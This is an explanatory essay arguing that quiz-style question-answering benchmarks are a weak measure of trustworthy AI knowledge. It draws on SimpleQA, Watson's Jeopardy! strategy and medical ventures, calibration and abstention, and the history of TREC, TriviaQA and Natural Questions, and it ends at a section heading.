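# Why trivia-style question answering is a poor proxy for trustworthy knowledge

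## What does a quiz question test, and what would make an answer trustworthy?

Question answering is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that builds systems to answer questions in ordinary language. In open-domain question answering, the questions may be on any subject, and the system is not given a passage that contains the answer. Researchers have often tested such systems with quiz questions. IBM built a computer, Watson, to play the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and in 2011 it beat two former champions. Developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, publish scores on sets of short factual questions. A fixed set of questions with a scoring rule is called a benchmark, and the most common rule is accuracy, the share of all the questions that the system answers correctly.

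A high score means that a system answered many questions correctly under test conditions, but a user needs to know whether to rely on the particular answer in front of them.

### The closed question

A quiz question is a closed question, with one short answer that its author fixed in advance. An example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the answer is Michio Sugeno. The question comes from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions built at the AI company OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024).

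The person who writes a quiz question already knows the answer. The philosopher of language Gaszczyk (2023), in *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions*, distinguishes exam questions from inquiries. People inquire because they lack the answer. They ask an exam question when they have the answer, or at least have access to it, and want the other person's knowledge on record. A game-show host with an answer sheet meets that condition without knowing any of the answers. This difference affects how useful a hesitant answer is. Suppose a friend wants to know when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, and you reply that you think it was 44 BC but that they shouldn't rely on your word. The year is wrong (it was 49 BC), but your answer also warned your friend, who will probably look it up. In an exam, only the year would go on record, and the hesitancy, as Gaszczyk points out, would not matter.

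A closed question must also have only one right answer, which takes work to ensure. The question writers for Wei and colleagues could not just ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct. They had to ask which city or which company. The answer also could not change over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. A second writer then answered every question independently, and the team dropped those on which the two disagreed. A third person answered a sample of 1,000, and the results suggested that about 3% of the questions still had problems, such as two reputable sources giving different dates.

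Quiz answers are short, so they can be marked instantly. In SimpleQA, about a third are dates and a quarter are people; most of the rest are numbers and places. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The SimpleQA team read 300 of these grades and disagreed with two. Cruder marking programs do worse. In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019) cite a *Jeopardy!* clue about the young riverboat hand who later wrote *Life on the Mississippi*. Most automatic scoring rules would mark "Samuel Clemens" wrong because the reference answer is Mark Twain.

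This preparation removes difficulties unrelated to the fact being tested, so a wrong answer is more likely to mean that the system lacked the fact. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger grant that trivia questions are fake, because the asker already knows the answer, but say they are no more fake than a final exam. The resulting test is narrow, however. Wei and colleagues chose short questions because a long reply may contain dozens of factual claims and is hard to mark. They left open whether a model that does well on short answers also gets its facts right in long ones.

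### Proxies, and how they fail

Every benchmark is a proxy, something people measure in place of what they want to know because it is easy to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a score gives evidence for a claim about the thing of interest. The review broke each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. Only 53% of the articles reviewed offered any evidence that the task and the metric represented the phenomenon.

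We can analyze a quiz benchmark in the same way. The task is a set of closed questions, and the metric is the share of right answers. These closely fit the phenomenon if it is how many facts of this sort the system can produce, but they leave out much of what matters if it is whether people can trust what the system tells them.

A score is a poor proxy if it can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. In the 1990s, for example, Texas used a statewide test to reward and sanction its schools, and scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared those gains with results from a national test that carried no rewards or penalties. Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of Texan fourth graders rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the group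 of pupils. On the national test, they rose by 0.13 to 0.15, about as much as scores in the rest of the country.

Klein and colleagues did not claim to know the cause, but they thought it plausible that schools were drilling pupils for the state exam, since the state published its questions every year and the next year's were much the same. They also conceded that a gap between two tests does not prove the national one right. The national test did show a large improvement in fourth-grade mathematics in Texas, though again a smaller one than the state test showed.

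In a side study of 20 Texan schools, pupils who did well on the state's mathematics test tended to do well on a separate written one, with a correlation of 0.46 (1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 none). When the researchers compared school averages instead, the correlation was 0.02. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and they declined to generalise from it, but the result is a useful warning that a test can be a fair proxy for one comparison and worthless for another.

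In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue that whenever people reward or select by an imperfect measure, they create pressure that tends to make it a worse guide to the goal, though often the measure and the goal diverge only partly. They call this proxy failure. Quiz benchmarks are vulnerable to it because developers compete on them. But a quiz score can mislead even when nobody has optimized for it, because it counts only right answers and leaves out several other things that users depend on.

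### What a person who relies on an answer needs

In *Trustworthy Algorithms*, a lecture that draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the statistician Spiegelhalter (2018) argued that organisations should aim to demonstrate trustworthiness rather than increase trust. He asked for trustworthy claims both about a system and by the system. A benchmark score is a claim about the system, but users have to deal with claims by the system, which are individual answers stated with a particular level of assurance.

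Users first need a model's confidence to match its accuracy, which is called calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives a large number of answers with 75% confidence each, about 75% of them are right. If the model is badly calibrated, users may trust an answer too much or waste time checking a correct one.

A model abstains when it declines to answer or replies "I don't know". Wei and colleagues describe the ideal model on their benchmark as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and abstains when it is not confident. Neither a wrong answer nor an abstention adds to accuracy, but an abstention leads users to look elsewhere, while a plausible wrong answer leaves them satisfied with something false.

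The answer should also stay the same when the question is asked on another day or in different words. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed this requirement from aviation and nuclear engineering. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average over the tasks. For example, two systems might each score 60% on ten questions. One always gets the same six right and the same four wrong, so *p* is always 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The other gets each question right in six runs out of ten, so *p* is 0.6 throughout and its consistency is 0.04. People can learn to work around the first system's weaknesses but not the second's.

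To test rewording, the team measured how much of its original accuracy a system kept when the same request was worded differently ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription"). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only modest consistency in all of them, though sensitivity to rewording varied widely. These were agents, systems that browse the web and operate software to complete a task, and they can go wrong in more ways than a model that answers a single question. The figures therefore do not carry over to quizzes, but the distinction still applies. Consistency alone does not make a system trustworthy, since it can give the same wrong date every time.

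Finally, a trustworthy answer has to fit the question the person really asked. Gaszczyk mentions the question "When did Pompey cross the Rubicon?" It has no correct answer, because Caesar crossed it, and a helpful reply would correct the mistake instead of supplying a year. Other questions are merely unclear. In a collection of real web searches, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger found a question about the year the US hockey team won the Olympics. The answer key gave 1960 and 1980, which is right for men's ice hockey but leaves out the women's victories in 1998 and 2018. People often begin their reply to such a question with "I assume you meant...". Competent quiz authors remove false premises and ambiguity before anyone plays, so their quizzes can't show how a system would handle them.

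### Two systems with the same accuracy

A single accuracy figure can conceal a lot about a question-answering system. The engineers who built Watson needed more than accuracy because *Jeopardy!* penalises wrong answers and lets contestants stay silent. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) therefore tracked both coverage, the share of questions the system chooses to answer (which they called "percent answered"), and precision, the share of those answers that are right. The system gives each candidate answer a confidence score and answers only when the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are any good, increases precision.

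Suppose two systems, A and B, each answer 100 questions and get 40 right, an accuracy of 40%. A gives every right answer a higher confidence score than any wrong one, while B's scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right. If each system answers only the 50 questions on which it is most confident, A gets 40 right, a precision of 80%. B gets about 20 right, so its precision is still about 40%. Ferrucci and colleagues describe this case, and the other figures in the table follow by arithmetic.

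| Questions answered, out of 100 | A: right / wrong | A: precision | B: right / wrong (on average) | B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 / 0 | 100% | 8 / 12 | 40% |
| 40 | 40 / 0 | 100% | 16 / 24 | 40% |
| 50 | 40 / 10 | 80% | 20 / 30 | 40% |
| 80 | 40 / 40 | 50% | 32 / 48 | 40% |
| 100 | 40 / 60 | 40% | 40 / 60 | 40% |

A benchmark that requires an answer to every question reports only the bottom row, where the two systems are identical. Yet A can withhold 60 answers and be right on all the rest, because it discards only errors until coverage drops below 40%. B is wrong on three in five of the answers it gives, however many it withholds, because it discards right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

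Accuracy equals coverage multiplied by precision. At half coverage, A's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. (The IBM team kept the word "accuracy" for the case in which a system answers every question, where accuracy and precision are equal.) A system can therefore gain accuracy by answering more questions even as its precision falls. Wei and colleagues reported a similar pattern among 2024 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly. But GPT-4o attempted nearly every question and was wrong on 61% of all the questions, whereas Claude declined about a third and was wrong on 36%. Claude therefore had higher precision, at 44.5% compared with 38% for GPT-4o.

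System A can rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it attached 99% confidence to its 40 right answers and 98% to its 60 wrong ones, the ranking would still be perfect, but anyone who took the percentages at face value would be badly misled. System B could attach 40% to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help a user decide which answers to believe. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "discrimination" for the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by their scores, and "calibration" for the match between stated confidence and results. A user needs discrimination to know which answers to check, and calibration to know how many errors to expect among the rest.

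Systems can improve in calibration without improving in discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents to rate their confidence after each task and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that require web browsing and multi-step reasoning, discrimination had not improved, and it had worsened in some of the newest models.

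## What did Watson's win on Jeopardy! show about machine knowledge?

Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the most successful human players of *Jeopardy!*, in a two-game match broadcast in February 2011. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. The match tested general knowledge, but also how well the players judged when to answer, how fast they pressed a button and how they bet.

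In each of the first two rounds, players choose from a board of 30 clues, each worth a sum of money. When the host finishes reading a clue, a light comes on, and the first player to press a button ("buzz in") may respond. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score. A wrong answer subtracts the same amount and gives the other players a chance to respond. For three hidden clues called Daily Doubles and a last clue called Final Jeopardy, players bet before they see the clue and then have to answer.

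### From a clue to an answer

IBM's engineers called Watson's question-answering software DeepQA. Ferrucci and colleagues explain it using clues such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", to which the answer is Nixon.

The software first parses the question and looks for the part that the answer would replace, which here is "He". It also looks for a word that gives the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about a chess move. The team found 2,500 different types in a sample of 20,000 clues. Special rules for the 200 most common types would have covered less than half of the sample.

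Watson then searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, literary works and databases, since it had no internet connection during play. It could look up an answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues. For the rest, it pulled several hundred candidate answers from the search results. The engineers wanted many candidates because later stages could not recover a correct answer that the search had missed. They aimed to have the correct answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions.

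A quick check then cuts the list to about 100 candidates, and the software searches again for evidence about each one. For Nixon, it finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs assess this evidence. One counts the words that the clue and the passage share, giving more weight to rare words. Another measures the longest stretch of similar text. Both give Ford almost the same score as Nixon, since both names are in the sentence. A third program compares who did what to whom, and scores Nixon higher because he received the pardon.

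Other programs check dates and places. One clue asked about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, and Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. The date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Another clue asked which country shares Chile's longest land border. Simple search scores favoured Bolivia, because its border dispute with Chile had often been in the news, but the geographical evidence and the better sources supported Argentina, the correct answer.

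Finally, the software merges different names for the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and turns each candidate's scores into one confidence value. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, give the formula. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the scores, the software computes a weighted sum

*E* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*E*)). A sum of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88%, and a sum of −2 gives 12%. The weights came from training on about 25,000 old *Jeopardy!* clues with known answers. Watson's confidence was thus an estimate of how often answers with similar evidence had been right on past clues from the same show.

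### When to buzz

Suppose a clue is worth *D* dollars and Watson's confidence in its best answer is *c*. If Watson answers, its score changes on average by *cD* − (1 − *c*)*D*, or (2*c* − 1)*D*. This is positive when *c* is above 50%. *Knowing what it knows*, IBM researcher Lenchner's account of the strategy, gives 50% as Watson's usual threshold.

The best threshold for winning the game can be lower, because a player who stays silent gives the others a chance to score. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Watson’s Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, worked this out for an average human player early in a game. In their simulations, a right answer to a $1,000 clue raised the player's chance of winning by about 3.25 percentage points; call this *G*. Staying silent changed it by about −0.96 points; call this *N*. A wrong answer costs the player *G* and also leaves the clue to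 the opponents, so answering is worthwhile if

*cG* + (1 − *c*)(*N* − *G*) ≥ *N*, which means *c* ≥ *G*/(2*G* − *N*).

With these numbers, the threshold is about 44%. Many of the former contestants who played practice games against Watson thought even 50% was surprisingly low. The IBM team still considered 50% prudent, because Watson was slightly overconfident around that level and its wrong answers there often helped its opponents find the right one.

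Near the end of a game, the threshold could move much further. In one practice game, a single $800 clue remained before Final Jeopardy, and Watson had $28,000 to its opponents' $13,500 and $12,800. A player who enters Final Jeopardy with more than twice anyone else's score can't lose if they bet little enough. Watson already had such a lead, but the second-placed player could end it by answering the clue correctly. A wrong answer from Watson would have cut its score to $27,200, still more than twice $13,500, so the opponent would still have needed to get the clue right. Watson therefore had nothing to lose by guessing, so the best threshold was zero. In other positions, where only a wrong answer could make it lose, Watson would stay silent however high its confidence.

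Viewers therefore could not infer from Watson's decision to answer that the answer had met a fixed standard of reliability. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) describes a talk in which David Ferrucci, who led the project, said that lowering the threshold when Watson was behind could make it look stupid. Colleagues had often told him he was "mucking with the IBM brand". A 50% threshold is sensible in a game where a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, but it would be far too low for most people who want to act on an answer. Murdock and Tesauro note that other uses may need other measures of success.

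### How good were the answers?

When the project began, the IBM team estimated that a champion-level system would have to answer about 70% of clues with a precision above 80%, in three seconds or less. They used nearly 2,000 past games to assess how human champions performed. The figures below come from Ferrucci and colleagues. PIQUANT was IBM's system before Watson.

| System or player | Share of *Jeopardy!* clues answered | Precision |
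|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical winners of past games | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, 74-game winning streak | 62% | 92% |

In 2010, Watson answered about 60% of all clues correctly (0.70 × 0.85) on test questions the team had kept separate from development. This was a large advance in both knowledge and judgment over PIQUANT, which had been right less than half the time even on the few clues where it was most confident.

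The human rows, however, are not directly comparable with Watson's, because a person in a real game answers only after beating two rivals to the buzzer, whereas the engineers measured Watson without rivals. Tesauro and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating how often players attempt to buzz, whether or not they get there first. They estimated that the ten best players in their records attempted 85.5% of clues, with 91.5% precision. If so, the best humans could answer more clues than the 2010 version of Watson, and more reliably. Watson improved further before the match, so this does not settle who knew more on the day, but Watson could have won without knowing more than Jennings and Rutter.

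IBM's earlier work had also shown that a system's score on one set of questions may be a poor guide to its score on another. IBM's PIQUANT system was among the top three to five in the TREC evaluations, a research series run by the US government, with an accuracy of about 33%. After four weeks of adaptation, it got 13% on a sample of 500 *Jeopardy!* clues. OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, fell from 45% on one set of TREC questions to below 15%. Part of the drop came from the different conditions at TREC, where the questions had a much simpler form, teams had a week to answer 500 of them, and OpenEphyra had used live web search. The IBM team acknowledged that more tuning would have improved both systems on *Jeopardy!*.

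DeepQA also had difficulty moving from *Jeopardy!* clues to TREC questions. In 2008 its accuracy was above 50% on *Jeopardy!* but only about 35% on TREC. Engineers then spent a few weeks adding components designed for TREC and retraining the stage that ranks answers, and TREC accuracy rose above 60%. When they repeated the experiment in 2010, it rose from 51% to 67%. These results are good evidence that the design could adapt to new tasks, as Ferrucci and colleagues concluded. But the system needed retraining before its skill carried over, even though both tasks consisted of short factual questions.

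### Speed, betting and luck

Watson received each clue as text when it appeared on the board. When the light came on to let players buzz, Watson received an electronic signal and used a mechanical thumb to press the same kind of button as the humans. Gondek (2010), in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!*, stressed that Watson could only react to the signal, whereas the best human players anticipate it and can beat Watson's fastest reaction. Anticipation is risky, though, because a player who presses too early is locked out for a fraction of a second.

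Watson had a clear advantage on the buzzer. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, reported that it could press the button within 10 milliseconds and that in one round it was first on 24 of the 30 clues. When three equally quick players all try to buzz, each should win about a third of the time. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that Watson won about 80% of such contests against two average players and about 70% against two players of the highest class. The best humans wanted to answer most clues, so buzzer speed often determined which of several players with an answer got to give it. Jennings said of the show that "the buzzer is all", as quoted in TIME's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson*. Even so, Markoff reported that neither Jennings nor Rutter thought Watson's speed was necessarily unfair.

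A fast answer is no more likely to be true than a slow one. At the end of 2008, DeepQA needed two hours on a single processor to answer one question. The engineers cut this to between three and five seconds by spreading the same kind of computation over about 2,500 processor cores. The extra processors made Watson fast enough to compete but didn't add any facts. Watson's speed did give some indication of its confidence, since according to Markoff it pressed the button more slowly when its confidence was lower. But the engineers had chosen to link the two, so the speed added no information beyond the confidence value itself.

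*Watson, come here, I want you*, a blog post written during the week of the match, suggested ways to remove the race to the buzzer. The show could choose at random among the players who buzz in the first few tenths of a second, or it could let everyone who buzzes answer, and score each player separately. The second method would have come much closer to measuring what the players knew and how well they judged their own answers.

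Betting and the choice of clues also affected the result. Watson used past games to predict where the Daily Doubles were, since a large bet on one can change a game. In simulations by Tesauro and colleagues, Watson won 50% of games when it used simple rules for its strategic decisions and 70% when it used its full set of strategies. Murdock and Tesauro point out that these strategies did not help Watson find correct answers. Its win rate could therefore rise by 20 points without any gain in knowledge.

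IBM and the show's producers also agreed to leave out clues that used pictures, sound or video, which Watson could not process, and clues that needed a spoken explanation from the host. In one category of the second kind, players had to split a word into two postal abbreviations and name the states, so that "Vain" gave Virginia and Indiana. Excluding these clues was reasonable for a test of reading and answering, but people who use a question-answering system often have to explain what they want it to do. The match did not test whether Watson could follow such an explanation.

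Before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues warned that a small number of games would not measure how well Watson answered questions in a statistically meaningful way. The practice games are better evidence. Watson won 47 of 73 games against ordinary former contestants and, after improvements, 39 of 55 against players who had reached the semi-finals or finals of the show's Tournament of Champions. The second win rate is 71%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Watson was therefore a strong player, but it lost almost three in ten of those games and could have lost the televised match with the same knowledge.

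### The Toronto answer

Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game. The Final Jeopardy category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle in that war. The answer is Chicago. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", where the question marks indicated low confidence.

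The error looked absurd because the category seemed to rule out a Canadian city. But Watson treated a category as one piece of evidence among many, because a strict rule could exclude correct answers. Gianchandani recounts that the engineers once required answers in the category "Months of the Year" to be one of the twelve months. Watson then missed a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar because the rule excluded Ramadan. Ferrucci told Markoff that the answers in a category about US cities might be people, mayors or even European cities. He also admitted that the team had "failed to deeply understand" what was going on with the airport clue.

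Watson's confidence was 14% for Toronto, 11% for Chicago and 10% for Omaha. On an ordinary clue it would not have buzzed in, but in Final Jeopardy it had to answer. A test that records only right and wrong answers would count this answer like any other error, even though the 14% was a clear warning not to rely on it. One answer can't show whether Watson's confidence was well calibrated.

Watson had bet only $947 of its $36,681, and it had placed the bet before the clue appeared. Its 14% confidence in its answer therefore could not have influenced the bet, though some observers took the small amount as another sign that Watson recognised its own uncertainty. Watson did estimate its chances from the category alone, and Tesauro and colleagues name US cities among the categories in which its confidence was unusually low. Its huge lead also made a small bet sensible.

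### From the quiz to the hospital

IBM moved quickly to apply Watson to medicine. In his report of the victory, Markoff wrote that the company would announce a project with Columbia University and the University of Maryland the next day, to build an assistant that doctors could question. He also wrote that Watson had shown a "facility with medical diagnosis" during the match, citing its correct answer of "narcolepsy" to a clue about a sleep disorder that can make people nod off while standing up. But the clue supplied the description, and Watson only had to name the disorder. A doctor has to work out which of a patient's complaints matter, what else to ask and which tests to order, and the patient may have more than one illness.

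Writers covering the plans to use Watson in medicine understood that it would need a different kind of output. Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions to Making Medical Diagnoses* (2011) pointed out that 80% confidence is enough to risk money on *Jeopardy!*, but a diagnosis with 80% confidence leaves a one in five chance that the patient has something else. The medical version therefore listed the possible answers with a probability for each. Murdock and Tesauro added that a tool for professionals has to give convincing evidence for its answers, and that this is hard to measure. IBM researchers also had to change the method. Watson matched a question to passages that contained candidate answers, but *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) noted that the questions in some important applications do not have this "factoid" character.

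Watson's results in medicine fell well short of the publicity. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported four years after the match that the predicted revolution in medicine had yet to occur, though the hospital physician Robert Wachter thought IBM was "making some headway". MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas started a pilot project with Watson in 2013, spent more than $60 million on it, and ended it without reaching its goals.

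IBM also sold a product called Watson for Oncology, which suggested treatments for patients already diagnosed with cancer. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that IBM had published no scientific papers on how the technology affected doctors and patients. The product processed medical studies, guidelines and doctors' notes, but its recommendations were based only on its training, not on its own insights from those data. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean cancer specialist who had used the product, said it was still at the "toddler stage" and that doctors should help it grow.

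More favourable evidence came from concordance studies, which count how often a system's recommendations match those of doctors. One study of 1,000 difficult cases found 99% agreement. Such a figure is hard to interpret because these studies treat the doctors' decisions as correct. A system that has learned to reproduce expert advice should agree with experts, and matching them counts as success even when they are wrong. High concordance can therefore show that a system has learned what it was taught without showing that patients do better when doctors use it.

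A result from the University of North Carolina is more informative because Watson gave experts something new to check. For some cancer patients there, it identified a gene as relevant to treatment when others had not. Diagnostics World News (2017) reported that the human team agreed with about 85% of these findings. That figure measures expert agreement, not the effect on patients.

IBM executives later blamed a shortage of data for the poor results. In 2022 the company sold its health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners for a reported $1 billion, after putting about $4 billion into it. The loss is weak evidence that Watson's advice was inaccurate, since a system can give good advice and still lose money.

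The medical failures count against the expectation that success on *Jeopardy!* would soon carry over to medicine. They do not show that the quiz system's answers or confidence values were worse than they seemed, because the medical products used different sources and training and had a different job. Watson learned to weigh evidence by training on about 25,000 clues, each with an agreed answer, and its adaptation to TREC also relied on questions with known answers. Cancer treatment has no comparable set of agreed answers. Specialists may disagree about the best treatment for a patient, and it may take years to find out how well the chosen one worked. Without reliable answers, engineers cannot train a system to weigh evidence in the same way, or check whether the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

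## How did quiz questions become a standard test for AI systems?

Quiz questions have agreed answers, which made them useful for training Watson and also appealed to other researchers. In 2017, two groups turned such questions into large public benchmarks. At first these tested whether a system could find an answer in documents. Around 2020, researchers began giving language models the same questions without any documents and treating the scores as a measure of how much the models knew.

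### Finding answers in documents

The American standards institute NIST runs TREC, an evaluation series in which IBM had competed before Watson. TREC added a question-answering track in 1999, which NIST's *Overview* describes as the first large-scale test of systems that answer questions on any subject. Each system searched a collection of news articles and returned short extracts. The most accurate systems found a correct response to more than two thirds of the questions. Simple word matching was good enough when extracts could be 250 characters long, but a 50-character limit required more sophisticated processing.

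By 2002, a system had to give one exact answer to each question and rank its answers by confidence. NIST's *Overview* of that year's track explains that a new measure, the confidence-weighted score, tested whether a system could recognise when it had found a correct answer. The score averages the share of right answers in the top one, the top two and so on down the ranking. Suppose a system gets three of five questions right, an accuracy of 60%. It scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 3/4 + 3/5)/5 = 0.87 if the right answers are at the top of its ranking, but (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/5 = 0.29 if they are at the bottom.

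TREC had only a few hundred questions a year, too few to train the neural networks that researchers were using by the mid-2010s. Some teams got more by paying people to read a passage and write questions about it. But these writers often borrowed words from the passage, which made the answers easier to find. Quiz questions avoided this problem because their writers had never seen the passages that researchers later paired with them.

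Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017), in *SearchQA*, collected 140,461 *Jeopardy!* clues from an archive website. One clue, given as an example in *Ask the Right Questions* (2017), is about a "Father of Our Country" who didn't really chop down a cherry tree (George Washington). The team entered each clue into Google and gave the system about 50 snippets from the search results. They deleted snippets that repeated the clue or contained words such as "quiz", so that a system could not copy the answer from a fan site. They also removed every clue whose snippets did not contain the answer, mainly to save computation. As a result, a system never had a good reason to abstain. The published data include each clue's dollar value, but Dunn and colleagues didn't use it, so a system lost no points for a wrong answer.

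*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) came out within weeks of SearchQA and became much better known. It paired about 96,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites with Wikipedia articles and web pages, and scored answers by exact match and F1. Exact match gives a point only if the answer is the same as the reference answer or another name for it on Wikipedia, such as Samuel Clemens for Mark Twain. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer is "Napoleonic Wars" and the system answers "Napoleonic", all of the system's words are right (a precision of 1), but it has only half of the reference words (a recall of 1/2). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 1 × ½ / (1 + ½), or about 0.67.

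The best system that Joshi and colleagues tested got 40% of the questions right by exact match, compared with about 80% for a person using the same Wikipedia articles. They told the person to abstain if the articles lacked the necessary facts, but the systems had no such option because the team had removed documents that did not contain the answer. In a footnote, the team says the data could support a version in which a system must learn when to abstain, which they leave to future work.

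In *Natural Questions* (2019), Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues used queries that several people had typed into Google within a short period. They kept queries of at least eight words that looked like questions and had a Wikipedia page among the top five results. About 50 annotators read these pages and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short one, such as a name, or marked that the page had no answer. The annotators found a long answer for 49% of the questions, and a short answer or a yes or no for 36%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the unanswered questions because they considered deciding whether to answer "a core part of the question answering task".

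People who searched Google presumably didn't know the answer, and this affects how hard the answer is to find. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) adapted five question sets so that systems had to search all of Wikipedia. They compared BM25, a standard method that looks for passages sharing words with the question, with a search method learned by a neural network. BM25 was sufficient when the questioner already knew the answer, but the learned method did better by up to 19 percentage points when the questioner wanted to find out.

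A likely reason is that quiz authors put helpful details into their questions. One TriviaQA question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City. A system that finds only who founded Salt Lake City can still answer Brigham Young. A good score on such questions could overstate how well a system would find answers to ordinary users' questions.

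### From documents to memory

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) argued that these questions could also measure how much knowledge a language model has stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers took models of several sizes, the largest with about 11 billion parameters, and trained them to answer from the question alone, a task they called "closed-book question answering." Accuracy on TriviaQA improved with model size.

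*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used a stricter version of the test. The team did not train GPT-3 on the question sets, though some prompts included a few sample questions and answers. With one sample, GPT-3 answered 68% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Three years earlier, the best system that Joshi and colleagues tested had answered 40% correctly when given the documents. The GPT-3 team found that scores rose smoothly with model size, and took this as a sign that larger models "continue to absorb knowledge".

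DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did the same with its Gopher models. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) uses TriviaQA and Natural Questions to measure the factual knowledge "recorded in the weights", which are the model's parameters. On Natural Questions, with 64 examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 0.8% for the smallest model to 28.2% for the largest, which had 280 billion parameters.

The closed-book test was convenient because developers needed no document collection or search engine, a program could mark the answers, and the result was a single number that rose steadily as models grew. That rise is evidence that larger models could produce more facts, since a model can rarely guess a novelist's name by chance.

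But the score was a rough measure of stored knowledge. GPT-3 answered 14.6% of Natural Questions correctly with no examples in the prompt and 29.9% with several. Its parameters were the same both times, so the examples must have helped it use what it had already stored or answer in the expected form. The Gopher team also noticed that their model tended to add extra information and that the marking program rejected many correct answers. Calderon and Yona (2026) reported in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* that leading models have encoded nearly all the facts they are asked about but struggle to recall many of them. Accuracy does not distinguish a fact the model never learned from one it failed to recall.

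Closed-book testing also removed the option of giving no answer. The Gopher team used Lee and colleagues' version of Natural Questions, which kept only questions with a short answer. An answer of "I don't know" therefore scored zero, the same as a made-up name.

The table compares the main question sets. The last column shows whether a system scored higher for abstaining than for answering wrongly, as a *Jeopardy!* contestant does.

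| Question set | Who wrote the questions | What the system received | Main score | Was a wrong answer worse than none? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1999 | Organisers and participants, for the most part | News articles | Rank of the first correct extract | No |
| TREC, 2002 | Mostly search-engine users | News articles | Confidence-weighted score | No, but confident errors cost more than hesitant ones |
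| SearchQA, 2017 | *Jeopardy!* writers | About 50 Google snippets | Accuracy or F1 | No |
| TriviaQA, 2017 | Quiz enthusiasts | Wikipedia articles or web pages | Exact match and F1 | No |
| Natural Questions, 2019 | Google users | One Wikipedia page | Precision and recall | Yes |
| TriviaQA and Natural Questions, closed-book, from 2020 | As above | The question alone | Exact match | No |
| SimpleQA, 2024 | People working for OpenAI | The question alone | F-score from three grades | Yes, slightly |
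| SimpleQA Verified, 2025 | As SimpleQA, with Google's corrections | The question alone | F-score from three grades | Yes, slightly |

### SimpleQA and the return of "not attempted"

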